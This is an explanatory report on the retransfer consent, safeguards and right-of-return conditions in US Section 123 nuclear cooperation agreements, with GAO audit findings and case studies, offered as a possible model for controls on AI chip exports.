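# Retransfer consent, fallback safeguards and the right of return in US nuclear cooperation agreements, and their use as a model for AI chip exports

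## How the United States attaches conditions to nuclear exports

A Section 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers peaceful nuclear trade between the United States and a foreign government or international body. US law requires one before American companies can export reactors, their main parts or reactor fuel. The partner accepts conditions that continue to apply after delivery. It needs American consent before it transfers the goods to anyone else or reprocesses the fuel, it must keep the goods under inspection for as long as it has them, and it may have to return them in some circumstances.

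### Why enrichment and reprocessing matter

These conditions exist because reactors and bombs use the same materials. A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Getting enough of either is the hardest step for a country that wants a bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021). Two ordinary industrial processes can supply these materials.

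Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, and most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, but the same technology can enrich uranium further. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research group in Washington, points out that the equipment for making reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

Reprocessing recovers uranium and plutonium from fuel that has been used in a reactor. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. The spent fuel is about 95 percent uranium, 1 percent plutonium and 4 percent highly radioactive fission products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). In the standard method, operators dissolve the fuel in nitric acid, separate the uranium and plutonium with solvents, and turn each into an oxide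 powder. Separation matters for weapons because the separated plutonium can be used in a warhead as well as in new fuel, while plutonium still mixed with fission products is generally less attractive to a bomb-maker.

For decades, the United States ran some of the world's largest reprocessing plants to make plutonium for weapons. A commercial plant operated at West Valley, New York, from 1966 to 1972, after which the country gave up commercial reprocessing because of its cost and the fear of proliferation. It has long tried to discourage other countries from building reprocessing plants. Few have pursued reprocessing, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites the risk from plutonium as one reason.

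Both processes are part of the civilian fuel cycle, so neither is evidence of a weapons programme. But a plant that makes fuel today could make weapons material under a later government. An exporter therefore has reason to want a say in what happens to its material long after the sale.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. No member may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons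 unless IAEA safeguards will cover the material.

In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so it does not expressly ban either. A member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A supplier that wants a veto over reprocessing, or protection that outlasts the buyer's membership of the treaty, has to negotiate for it separately.

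Safeguards are the checks by which the IAEA verifies that a state is keeping its promise. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons, the government reports what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors audit the records, verify the inventory, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals. Routine inspections are limited to the "strategic points" through which material should flow, but the agency can seek a special inspection if the state's information is inadequate. The agency's page *Safeguards legal framework* lists two other kinds of agreement: voluntary offers from the five nuclear-weapon states, and agreements on specific items with countries outside the NPT, such as India.

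According to the Arms Control Association, IAEA inspectors used to check only the sites and materials that each state had declared, and Iraq, an NPT member, evaded them by working elsewhere. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that helps inspectors look for undeclared activities. A state that adopts it must provide information about, and access to, every part of its fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a place on a site they are already visiting, and they can take environmental samples outside declared locations.

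The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and US law does not make it a firm condition of nuclear trade. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil have not signed one, but both have Section 123 agreements with the United States. The US-Saudi agreement of July 2026 uses a bilateral safeguards arrangement in place of an Additional Protocol, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to come into force in December.

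### How an agreement comes into force

Kerr and Nikitin's primer for the US Congress, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), describes a Section 123 agreement as a framework that authorises cooperation but does not guarantee it, so signing one does not oblige anyone to buy or sell a reactor.

The State Department negotiates the agreement with technical help from the Department of Energy, which must concur. The negotiators also consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses civilian reactors. The State Department writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement analysing whether the draft meets each legal condition and has adequate controls. The President must then determine in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to them.

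By law, the agreement then goes to Congress for 30 days of consultation with the foreign affairs committees of the two chambers, followed by 60 days before Congress as a whole. Presidents have usually run the two periods back to back. Both are counted in days of "continuous session", which include weekends but not recesses of more than three days, and the count starts again if Congress adjourns its final session before the period is over. The 90 days can therefore take much longer than three months. President Obama submitted a renewed agreement with Norway on 14 June 2016, and by December there was enough doubt about whether the period would end in time that Congress passed a law to approve the agreement outright.

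An agreement can ordinarily take effect without a vote in Congress once the 60 days are over, unless a joint resolution of disapproval has become law. The President can veto such a resolution, so opponents may need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. This procedure applies to agreements that cover reactors above five megawatts of thermal output, or the fuel for them. (Kerr and Nikitin give the threshold in electric megawatts, but the statute specifies thermal.) Agreements below that threshold go to the committees for 30 days.

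Even with an agreement in force, each export of nuclear material or equipment needs its own licence or other authorisation. The NRC must apply criteria that largely repeat the agreement's conditions: safeguards, no explosive use, physical security, and no retransfer or reprocessing without American approval. The executive branch must also judge that the export will not be "inimical to the common defense and security". If the NRC finds that an export fails the criteria, the President can still authorise it on the ground that refusal would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or endanger security, and Congress then has 60 days to object. Later requests, such as those for permission to reprocess, go through a separate procedure known as a subsequent arrangement. Section 129 of the Act also requires the United States to end exports after certain acts, such as a nuclear test, unless the President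 waives the requirement.

Some nuclear trade falls outside these rules. The Secretary of Energy can authorise transfers of unclassified reactor technology and services without a Section 123 agreement, and the Commerce Department controls exports of nuclear-related dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses.

### The nine conditions

The first subsection of Section 123 (42 U.S.C. § 2153) lists nine conditions for a civilian agreement. The table summarizes them, with the four that give the United States continuing powers over exported goods in bold.

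| Paragraph | Condition | Partners bound | Legal requirement since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | **Safeguards continue for as long as the partner has the items, even if the agreement ends** | All | 1978 |
| 2 | IAEA safeguards cover all nuclear material in all the country's peaceful activities, as a condition of continued supply | States without nuclear weapons | 1978 |
| 3 | No use for nuclear explosives, for research on them or for any other military purpose | All | Before 1978 |
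| **4** | **The United States may require the return of supplied items, and of special nuclear material produced with them, if the partner detonates a nuclear device or ends or abrogates an IAEA safeguards agreement** | All except nuclear-weapon states | 1978 |
| **5** | **No transfer to unauthorised persons, or beyond the partner's jurisdiction or control, without US consent** | All | Before 1978 |
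| 6 | Adequate physical security | All | Before 1978 |
| **7** | **No enrichment or reprocessing without prior US approval, and no other change in form or content of plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched above 20 percent or irradiated material** | All | 1978 |
| 8 | No storage of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium enriched above 20 percent in a facility that the United States has not approved in advance | All | 1978 |
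| 9 | Material and facilities that the partner makes with transferred sensitive nuclear technology carry all the same conditions | All | 1978 |

"Special nuclear material" in paragraph 4 means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Including it extends the conditions to material that the United States never shipped. For example, if a partner runs an American reactor on fuel from elsewhere, the plutonium that forms in that fuel is still subject to the agreement.

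Paragraph 1 refers to "safeguards as set forth in the agreement", whereas paragraph 2 refers specifically to IAEA safeguards. The wording of paragraph 1 leaves room for fallback safeguards, meaning inspection by the United States or another agreed body if the IAEA is not carrying out its safeguards role. Paragraph 1 is also the only one of the nine that expressly provides for its requirement to continue after the agreement ends. Whether the consent rights and the right of return also continue depends on the wording of each agreement.

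The list requires a partner to give the United States a right of approval over enrichment and reprocessing of material covered by the agreement, but it doesn't require the partner to give up enrichment or reprocessing altogether. Some experts have argued for such a rule, and the United States has sought that promise from certain countries.

Most of the list comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. According to the amendment notes under *Cooperation with other nations* in the 2014 edition of the U.S. Code, the older law already required guarantees on peaceful use, retransfer and physical security, and the Act revised those three and added the other six. Retransfer consent has therefore been a legal requirement for longer than the other three powers. The Act also put the State Department in charge of negotiating, let Congress review export licences, and introduced the rule that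 exports stop if a country tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards.

The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions if he determines that including it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger the common defence and security. Since 1985, an exempt agreement cannot take effect unless Congress approves it in a joint resolution that becomes law. An ordinary agreement can take effect without a vote in Congress, so a President has a strong reason to negotiate for all nine conditions.

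Kerr and Nikitin class every agreement now in force as non-exempt, but a 2006 law separately exempted nuclear cooperation with India from some of the Act's requirements. Congress approved the agreement with India by statute in 2008. India has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, so it could hardly have met the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

The nuclear-weapon states need no exemption, because the statute excuses them from comprehensive safeguards and the right of return. The other seven conditions still apply to them, so Russia and China, which both have agreements in force, must request US consent just as other partners do. A former State Department official, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), argues that the details of these agreements matter a good deal even though such partners already have nuclear weapons. He cites the 2015 agreement with China,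 which became a problem when it turned out that China was illicitly repurposing Western nuclear technology.

Kerr and Nikitin list 26 agreements in force as of September 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, they cover 50 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan. There are far more countries than agreements because a single agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, covers all 27 of its members. In February 2026 the United States and Armenia announced that they had finished negotiating another agreement, in a joint statement carried by the Armenian outlet 1lurer (2026). Most agreements run for 30 years, and not all renew automatically. Argentina's expires in October 2027 unless both sides agree to extend it.

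These clauses are relevant to AI chips because the exporter's problem is similar. An AI accelerator, a chip built for training and running AI models, is also a dual-use good that a small number of suppliers sell abroad. The same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and it may change hands or uses for years after the exporting government has assessed the buyer and granted a licence. Through its nuclear agreements, the United States has long tried to keep a say over exported goods during those years, and over what the buyer makes with them. The legal framework for these agreements does not extend to chips. Even nuclear-related dual-use goods need no Section 123 agreement, and the Commerce Department controls their export, as it does for chips. Policymakers could therefore borrow only the clauses themselves, and tracking a data centre is very different from tracking a plutonium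 inventory.

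## Which items the conditions follow, and how they are tracked

The conditions of a Section 123 agreement apply to particular items, so the United States can use its rights only if it knows which items those are. Material that carries the conditions is called "US-obligated". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines this in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) as nuclear material transferred from the United States, plus any special nuclear material that a partner produces abroad with US-supplied material or reactors.

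An obligation is a legal label that does not depend on who owns the uranium, and the country of origin alone does not determine it. Uranium from Namibia and Uzbekistan enters the United States without an obligation because neither country has a cooperation agreement with the United States. Kazakhstan and Russia do have agreements but have sent some uranium outside them, and that uranium is also unobligated. Before each US export, the United States and the partner country exchange diplomatic notes, and the partner confirms in writing that the agreement will apply to the shipment.

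### Fuel, reactors, plutonium and copied plants

The agreement covers American fuel and the plutonium that forms in it, wherever the reactor came from. It also covers plutonium that forms in any country's fuel when the reactor is American.

Some paragraphs of Section 123, however, cover material "used in" American equipment, while others cover only what the United States supplied and the special nuclear material that results. The table shows the legal minimum for a partner without nuclear weapons, but an individual agreement can go further.

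| Item | Safeguards | Consent before retransfer | Consent before enrichment or reprocessing | Right of return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-supplied fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-supplied reactor | Yes | Yes | Does not arise | Yes |
| Another supplier's enriched fuel, used in a US-supplied reactor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Plutonium formed in US-supplied fuel, or in any fuel in a US-supplied reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

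The two gaps in the third row matter less than they seem to, because plutonium starts to form as soon as the reactor runs, and the partner cannot ship the used fuel abroad without the plutonium inside it.

Coverage extends beyond the first batch of plutonium to later ones. A supply agreement between the IAEA, Morocco and the United States applies to the supplied material and to "any special fissionable material produced through its use, including subsequent generations". ("Special fissionable material" is the international term for roughly what US law calls special nuclear material.) If an operator extracts plutonium from American fuel, makes new fuel with it and burns that in a reactor of its own design, the plutonium in the second batch of spent fuel is still covered, and so is any in a third. The Moroccan agreement also names the only institution that may use the material and requires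 the material to stay there unless both governments agree otherwise.

Sensitive nuclear technology, broadly the unpublished know-how for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, takes the conditions furthest from the original export. A plant that a partner builds with such know-how from the United States is covered even if no American hardware ever crossed the border. Proving that a plant is a copy could be difficult. Early guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, dealt with this by asking the buyer to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed period. The text published by the IAEA counts a plant as the same type if it uses the same or similar physical or chemical processes, so the supplier need not show where the design came from. (For chip exports, the corresponding question is whether an AI model counts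 as a product of the chips that trained it.)

### Why safeguards outlast the agreement

Paragraph 1 of Section 123 requires safeguards to continue after an agreement expires, which GAO calls "safeguards in perpetuity" in its audit. Agreements usually last 30 years, while plutonium's main isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Without this requirement, a partner could take delivery, wait for the agreement to expire, and then keep the plutonium without inspection under that agreement.

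An export carries the obligations in force when it was transferred, so a stricter law passed later does not automatically apply to it. NRC and State Department officials told GAO that three countries had received US material before 1978 and had never made the same physical security commitments as later partners.

### Keeping obligations on interchangeable material

The nuclear industry treats uranium of a given grade as interchangeable, and plants mix material from many sources. Once it is mixed, nobody can identify the American uranium, so governments track obligations in their accounts as quantities of material.

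The same uranium can also carry obligations to several countries at once. GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016), an audit of foreign-obligated material in the United States, gives an example. Uranium mined in Australia may carry an Australian obligation. It may then gain a Canadian one at a plant that uses Canadian technology to prepare it for enrichment, a Euratom one at an enrichment plant with European technology, and a Japanese one at a fuel factory with Japanese technology. An American utility that buys the fuel then holds material with obligations to four partners.

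A reactor that burns fuel from several suppliers raises a different problem, because plutonium forms in all of it. The usual solution is proportional attribution: the US-obligated share of the plutonium equals the US-obligated share of the fuel that produced it. Suppose that a reactor burns 30 tonnes of fuel, of which 20 tonnes are US-obligated, and that the used fuel contains 300 kg of plutonium. The covered amount is

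300 kg × (20 ÷ 30) = 200 kg.

The other 100 kg is outside the American account, though it may be in another supplier's. If the reactor came from the United States, all 300 kg is covered, wherever the fuel came from. The 100 kg difference is large by weapons standards, since IAEA guidelines put 2 kg or more of separated plutonium in the most strictly protected class. The formula is a convention, because the amount of plutonium in a tonne of fuel depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. The formula also means that a partner can shrink the American share by buying fuel elsewhere, but only if its reactor is not American.

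Because obligations are entries in an account, two facilities can swap them without moving any material. Suppose Facility A holds 100 kg of low-enriched uranium (below 20 percent uranium-235), all of it obligated to Australia, and Facility B holds 100 kg of the same grade, none of it obligated. They agree to exchange obligations on 25 kg. Facility A now has 75 kg of obligated uranium and 25 kg of unobligated, and Facility B has 25 kg of obligated and 75 kg of unobligated. Australia's conditions still cover 100 kg in the United States.

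Exchanging obligations between two lots of material works only if the lots are equivalent. Otherwise an operator could move an obligation from enriched uranium to the same weight of natural uranium, leaving the foreign partner with conditions on material much less useful for weapons. US guidance encourages facilities to exchange like types and quantities.

GAO counted 817 such exchanges between American facilities from October 2003 to November 2015. Commercial facilities licensed by the NRC made 802 of them. Their main reasons were to give utilities fuel with the obligations they wanted (or with none, which simplifies bookkeeping) and to avoid the cost and risk of moving uranium by road. One licensee said it "could not operate" without the exchanges. About 92 percent involved Australian or Canadian obligations, and only two involved plutonium.

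Swaps also help to preserve the unobligated fuel that the United States needs for military use. It makes tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of its warheads, in a civilian reactor in Tennessee. American law and policy require the fuel for this to be entirely unobligated, because foreign partners have supplied their uranium for peaceful use only. Such fuel has been getting scarcer, and the last American-owned enrichment plant shut in 2013. When a swap brings foreign uranium into the weapons programme, an equal amount of American uranium leaves it, so the total reserved for peaceful use stays the same. A sceptic might still object that foreign uranium is entering the programme by way of the accounts, but anyone who accepts obligations on fungible material has to accept this, because those obligations only ever guaranteed quantities.

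### The American database

The United States keeps these accounts in the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, manages the system and splits its cost, about $4 million a year, with the NRC. Around 420 companies, universities and government sites report to NMMSS, which processes about a million transactions a year. It covers 17 materials and records foreign obligations on six of them. When two facilities exchange obligations, both file the same form, one as the "shipper" of the obligation and the other as the "receiver".

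The government uses this information to produce annual reports for partners on how much of their material is in the United States. The reports generally give national totals and do not list facilities. GAO tested the procedures and found them generally reliable, except that some facilities had carried negative balances for long periods. A negative balance occurs when a facility trades away more of a material than it physically has. In some circumstances, this could put the United States in breach of an agreement.

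The agencies have since tightened the system. According to GAO's follow-up, NNSA introduced a report in September 2017 on each facility's obligations, and staff now use it monthly. Under NRC's 2018 rules, revised in August 2020, facilities are to take special care to avoid negative balances. The database cannot close a facility's accounts for a period until the facility's obligations balance.

### What the 2011 audit found abroad

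The system is much weaker for American material in other countries. The database holds good records of what the United States has exported, but it does not collect data on whether a reactor has burned the fuel, how much plutonium has formed, or whether anyone has reprocessed it. The officials who run the database told GAO that nobody should use it to estimate current foreign inventories. So the United States can tell Australia how much Australian-obligated uranium is in the United States, but it could not draw up an equivalent list of its own material overseas.

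GAO's audit ran from September 2010 to June 2011. The auditors read all 27 agreements then in force, compared the database with other government records, interviewed officials, visited sites in four countries, and reviewed the available records of US security visits since 1974. They also asked several offices at the Department of Energy and the NRC for a current inventory of US nuclear material abroad, by country and facility, but neither agency provided one.

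Part of the explanation is that Section 123 does not require partners to report how much they hold or where they keep it. All the agreements except the Chinese one and three from before 1978 obliged partners to give inventory information on request, but the United States had not asked systematically. It had arrangements with only five partners for an annual reconciliation, in which the two governments compare records and correct them for fuel that reactors have consumed. Only one of the five gave figures for each facility. According to an Energy Department presentation, the report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom, which then had 27 member states, was a single page. Officials conceded that they might not have accurate information about the other 21 partners.

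IAEA inspections do not fill this gap. Inspectors check a country's nuclear material whatever its source, and the agency does not track which of it is US-obligated. The agency also treats inventory data as confidential, so it does not share it with the US government unless the parties have agreed.

The United States had made one serious attempt at a count. In 1992 Congress told the NRC to report on the location and status of all the highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) that the country had exported. The NRC replied in January 1993 that it could not reconcile American and foreign records in the 90 days allowed. GAO reviewed the working papers and found that the agencies had verified the location of 1,160 kg out of an estimated 17,500 kg, or less than 7 percent. (GAO describes the larger figure both as the amount exported and as the amount still abroad.) American estimates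 matched the partner's figures in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight the partner did not answer in time. Most of the matches presumably involved small holdings, since the verified total was so low. The rest of the uranium was not necessarily missing, but GAO found no sign that anyone had finished the reconciliation, which the 1993 report described as "underway".

Plutonium tracking was no better. In 1995 the US government estimated that plants in Europe and Japan would separate 250 tons of US-obligated plutonium over the following 10 to 20 years. GAO concluded that the United States would be unable to identify which European countries or facilities held it.

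These gaps weaken the consent rights, because American officials who don't know what a partner has are unlikely to notice if it reprocesses or moves something without asking. GAO said it was unknown whether the United States was fully exercising those rights.

### Checking physical security

Agreements since 1978 require the partner to keep US-obligated material physically secure, and most allow the two governments to consult about whether the security measures are adequate. None of the 27 agreements gave American officials a specific right to visit sites and check those measures. Governments regard the protection of nuclear sites as a sovereign matter, so US teams visit only with permission. The United States has had some leverage when a country wanted more fuel. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a US team visited a site after the partner had applied for highly enriched uranium.

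Between 1994 and 2010 the teams made 55 visits. Sites met the IAEA's security guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. For the other seven, the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing. The agencies gave priority to sites with weapon-usable material and to places with known problems, so these results do not show how common poor security was across all foreign sites.

The agencies' record on follow-up is harder to excuse. They aimed to make a visit every five years to each country with a "Category I" quantity of US material, meaning at least 2 kg of separated plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in fresh highly enriched uranium. GAO estimated that they met this goal for two countries and missed it for 21. Teams had never visited 12 facilities that had received such quantities. When a site had fallen short, they took at least five years to return in 13 of 21 cases.

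### The agencies' reply

The Department of Energy, the NRC and the State Department disagreed with GAO's main recommendations, which included annual reconciliations with every partner. They thought these were impractical and unnecessary, because the IAEA already tracked nuclear material and neither the law nor the agreements required more. The NRC added that GAO had not shown that any partner had diverted US material to weapons or was likely to.

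They also warned that partners could demand the same rights in return, and the United States would then have to share sensitive details of its own sites with dozens of countries. Even routine accounting could become lopsided, because in a facility-by-facility exchange Australia would report on a few sites and the United States on hundreds. The State Department expected buyers to turn to suppliers with lighter conditions.

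I find it easiest to side with the agencies on spent power-reactor fuel.

Spent fuel is bulky and highly radioactive, and the NRC argued reasonably that it is enough to know that the fuel is in storage under IAEA safeguards. This argument does not apply to highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, because the NRC itself called knowledge of those inventories "very important". The agencies offered no analysis of cost, and GAO pointed out that Australia, which produces about 13 percent of the world's uranium exports, already reconciles its accounts with every partner each year and reports the results to its parliament.

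The State Department also said that partners had admitted US teams to every site the teams had asked to visit. Even if so, that record does not cover other sites. Energy Department officials preferred to judge the visits by whether nuclear material had been stolen. They knew of no thefts since the 1970s, when someone stole two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium. GAO considered this a poor measure because the US government kept such limited inventories of the material.

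### What has changed since

The agencies later did part of what GAO had recommended. In June 2013 the Department of Energy completed its first inventory of US-origin highly enriched uranium abroad, which totaled more than 13,000 kg, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015). The inventory covered only uranium that the United States had exported. In September 2015 the department still had no equivalent inventory of US-obligated separated plutonium, which is harder to count because much of it formed in foreign reactors and never appeared in American export records. The department had planned to account for all civilian plutonium by the end of 2016.

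The number of places to track has also fallen. *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) cites an NNSA spokeswoman who said that 28 countries and Taiwan no longer had any highly enriched uranium.

Security results improved as well. US teams assessed 43 sites between April 2009 and March 2015, and 32 met the guidelines on the first visit. (GAO lists another 13 that did not, for a total of 45, and does not explain the discrepancy.) The earlier audit counted visits rather than sites, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. But GAO identified 11 sites, four of them in Category I, that no US team had visited for at least 20 years. Together they held nearly 3,600 kg of US-origin highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy said that political circumstances had delayed or prevented some visits, and GAO replied that it was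 unclear whether the department had tried to visit all the sites.

GAO now lists its 2015 recommendation on these visits as implemented. The explanation is that teams have visited all Category I sites "to the extent practicable given access concerns". But this refers to work the department finished by September 2014, a year before the audit that found four such sites unvisited, so it is not evidence that anyone has visited them since.

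## Consent before an item is passed to a third country

Under paragraph 5 of Section 123, the partner promises that what it receives "will not be transferred to unauthorized persons or beyond the jurisdiction or control" of the partner without US consent. As printed in the U.S. Code, the promise covers nuclear material, reactors and other nuclear facilities supplied under the agreement, and special nuclear material produced with any of these. It also covers Restricted Data, the legal term for still-classified information about nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or its use for energy. The promise does not mention individual reactor parts or unclassified know-how, which other rules cover.

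### Unauthorised persons and foreign jurisdictions

The words about unauthorised persons matter when an item is passed to someone else within the same country. Before an export of laboratory samples containing 420 g of uranium, Miyabayashi, a Japanese diplomat, confirmed in writing that both governments had authorised the named recipients to receive and possess the material. If a recipient had wanted to give the samples to a laboratory in the same country that neither government had authorised, it would have needed American consent.

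The consent requirement is harder to apply when a foreign investor buys the company that runs the laboratory. The samples have not moved, the same legal person still holds them, and Japan still has jurisdiction over both. On a plain reading, there is no transfer for the United States to approve, even though the new owner may now decide who works with the material. The word "control" does little to change this, because it refers to the partner country's control, not the shareholders'. If the investor bought the samples instead of the company, it would be a new holder and would need authorisation. To stop the purchase of the company, the United States would probably have to rely on the partner country's own licensing and investment rules.

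Whether a shipment leaves the partner's jurisdiction depends on who the partner is. Euratom counts as a single partner, so under the statute's wording a shipment from a Dutch plant to a German one does not. At a 1978 hearing, published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (1979), NRC commissioner Peter Bradford said that American control over plutonium moving between Euratom countries was "not as strong as our control over transfers out of Euratom".

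Even small shipments need approval if they leave Euratom. The Department of Energy's *Atomic energy agreements; subsequent arrangements* (2006) covered material that Studsvik, a Swedish nuclear company, wanted to send to a Norwegian institute for examination and then take back. Norway is outside Euratom and has its own agreement with the United States. Britain has also had one since the end of 2020, so a shipment from France to Britain, once internal to Euratom, now goes from one US partner to another.

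### Export licences and reactor parts

A recipient needs retransfer consent to send an item on to a third country, because the export licence authorises only the original shipment from the United States. For example, the Canadian company Cameco obtained uranium from American suppliers under an export licence and held it in Ontario. It needed a separate approval to send the uranium to the Netherlands for enrichment, and the Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2015) covers its request.

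Section 109 of the Atomic Energy Act sets a separate retransfer condition for some reactor parts. It requires the NRC to identify parts that are "especially relevant from the standpoint of export control". According to Kerr and Nikitin, a recipient of such parts must accept IAEA safeguards on them, keep them out of nuclear explosives, and obtain US consent before passing them on. Because these conditions come from the licensing rules, they can apply to a recipient whose country has no Section 123 agreement. The NRC cannot license a whole reactor, nuclear material, or a plant designed to produce special nuclear material this way.

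### How a request goes through

Section 131 sets out the procedure for approving a retransfer under an agreement. The first step below comes from practice, and the rest are from the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*.

1. The company that holds the material, or its government, asks the Department of Energy for approval. The nuclear trade has called these "MB-10 requests".
2. The Secretary of Energy must obtain the agreement of the Secretary of State and consult the NRC and the Secretary of Defense. The State Department leads any negotiations on policy.
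3. If any of these four thinks that the arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation", the State Department writes an assessment of the safeguards and other controls. It normally has 60 days.
4. The Secretary of Energy determines in writing that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security".
5. The department publishes the proposal and this finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and waits at least 15 days.
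6. Some requests also require a report to the foreign affairs committees of both chambers, giving the reasons for approval, and a wait of 15 days of continuous session. These are requests to send material abroad for reprocessing, to reprocess it, or to retransfer more than 500 g of plutonium that reprocessing has separated.

In an emergency, the President can replace the session days with 15 calendar days. For some reprocessing plants, the two Secretaries must also judge that proliferation risk will not significantly increase. In doing so, they must give most weight to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion. A shipment of more than 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium requires the Secretary of Defense's view on protection against theft and terrorism.

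Congress gets notice of a reprocessing request but has no special power to veto it. It can pass a law, which is barely feasible in 15 days, or put pressure on the administration. Congress has also restricted approvals in advance through a 2010 law that forbids retransfers to countries with companies or other bodies under sanctions for certain nuclear-weapons dealings with Iran. The President can waive the ban.

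### A shipment from Australia to France

In November 2017 the French and Australian governments agreed that the French company now called Orano would use its plant at La Hague to reprocess spent fuel from OPAL, Australia's research reactor. The reprocessing could continue until the end of 2034, according to Schneider (2018), in *France signs agreement with Australia on research reactor fuel reprocessing*. Because the fuel was US-obligated, Australia also needed American consent to send it to France.

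The United States considered the shipments separately. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2018) covered 236 fuel assemblies. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) covered another 186, which contained about 425 kg of low-enriched uranium and 4 kg of plutonium. If separated, the plutonium would be twice the Category I minimum.

The acting head of the NNSA signed the second notice on 30 April 2025, and the Federal Register published it on 8 May. The earliest date for approval was 23 May. Because the fuel was going for reprocessing, the department also had to report to the two committees and wait for 15 days of continuous session, which could overlap with the public notice period. The notice cited the American agreements with Australia and Euratom because the material was moving from one partner's jurisdiction to the other's.

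It also specified that Orano would own the recovered uranium and plutonium. The plutonium would go into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, for civilian power plants in France or elsewhere in the European Union, or Orano would dispose of it on terms acceptable to the United States. The department found that the transfer would not be inimical to American security and would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. It did not give its reasons in the notice, so outsiders could not assess that judgement, although they could check the quantities and the destination.

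The fuel left Lucas Heights on 3–4 September and went by road to a port in New South Wales, where workers loaded it onto a specially built ship, according to *Safe export of spent fuel* by ANSTO, the Australian agency that runs the reactor. ANSTO counted this as its ninth export of spent fuel. It had last sent some to France in 2018.

### The first test, in 1978

The first request to reprocess fuel under Section 131 was much more contentious. In August 1978 the Department of Energy told Congress that it intended to let Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) send 126 spent fuel assemblies, about 24 tons, from its Fukushima plant to Windscale in England. On 15 September, six days before the waiting period ended, Jonathan Bingham, chair of the responsible House subcommittee, sent the President his objections, and the administration put off its decision.

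One objection was legal. The department had treated the reprocessing plant at Windscale as an existing plant, which would have exempted it from the stricter test of proliferation risk, but the plant was still only planned. The department withdrew that argument and submitted a new analysis under the stricter test, with the same conclusion.

The other objection was that TEPCO did not need to move the fuel. Since 1977 the Carter administration had approved such transfers only when a storage shortage threatened to shut down a reactor. NRC staff described the standard as "a clear showing of a vital need". TEPCO's case depended on the following figures, which both sides presented to the House Committee on International Relations.

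| Storage pool at Fukushima Unit 2 | Fuel assemblies |
| --- | --- |
| Total positions | 820 |
| Already holding spent fuel | 151 |
| Blocked by damaged equipment | 118 |
| Needed for spent fuel from the next refuelling | 96 |
| Remaining space | 455 |
| Space needed to empty the whole reactor in an emergency | 548 |
| Shortfall | 93 |

Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, accepted most of these numbers but thought TEPCO could easily make up the shortfall. The reactor was due to be shut from December until about June 1979, and it would not need the full emergency space until it restarted. TEPCO therefore had eight months to fit denser racks in a quarter of the pool, while American utilities took about two weeks to refit a whole pool.

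John Deutch, for the Department of Energy, replied that Japanese rules required the emergency space at all times and that analysts in Washington should not substitute their judgement for that of engineers running a plant. A colleague added that TEPCO was short of staff, and that fitting the racks before December would delay the shutdown and could leave the reactor unavailable for the summer peak in demand. The department had not sent anyone to Japan to check. Bradford said the department had still not explained why the work would take TEPCO so much longer than it took American utilities. He and another NRC commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, had advised against approval.

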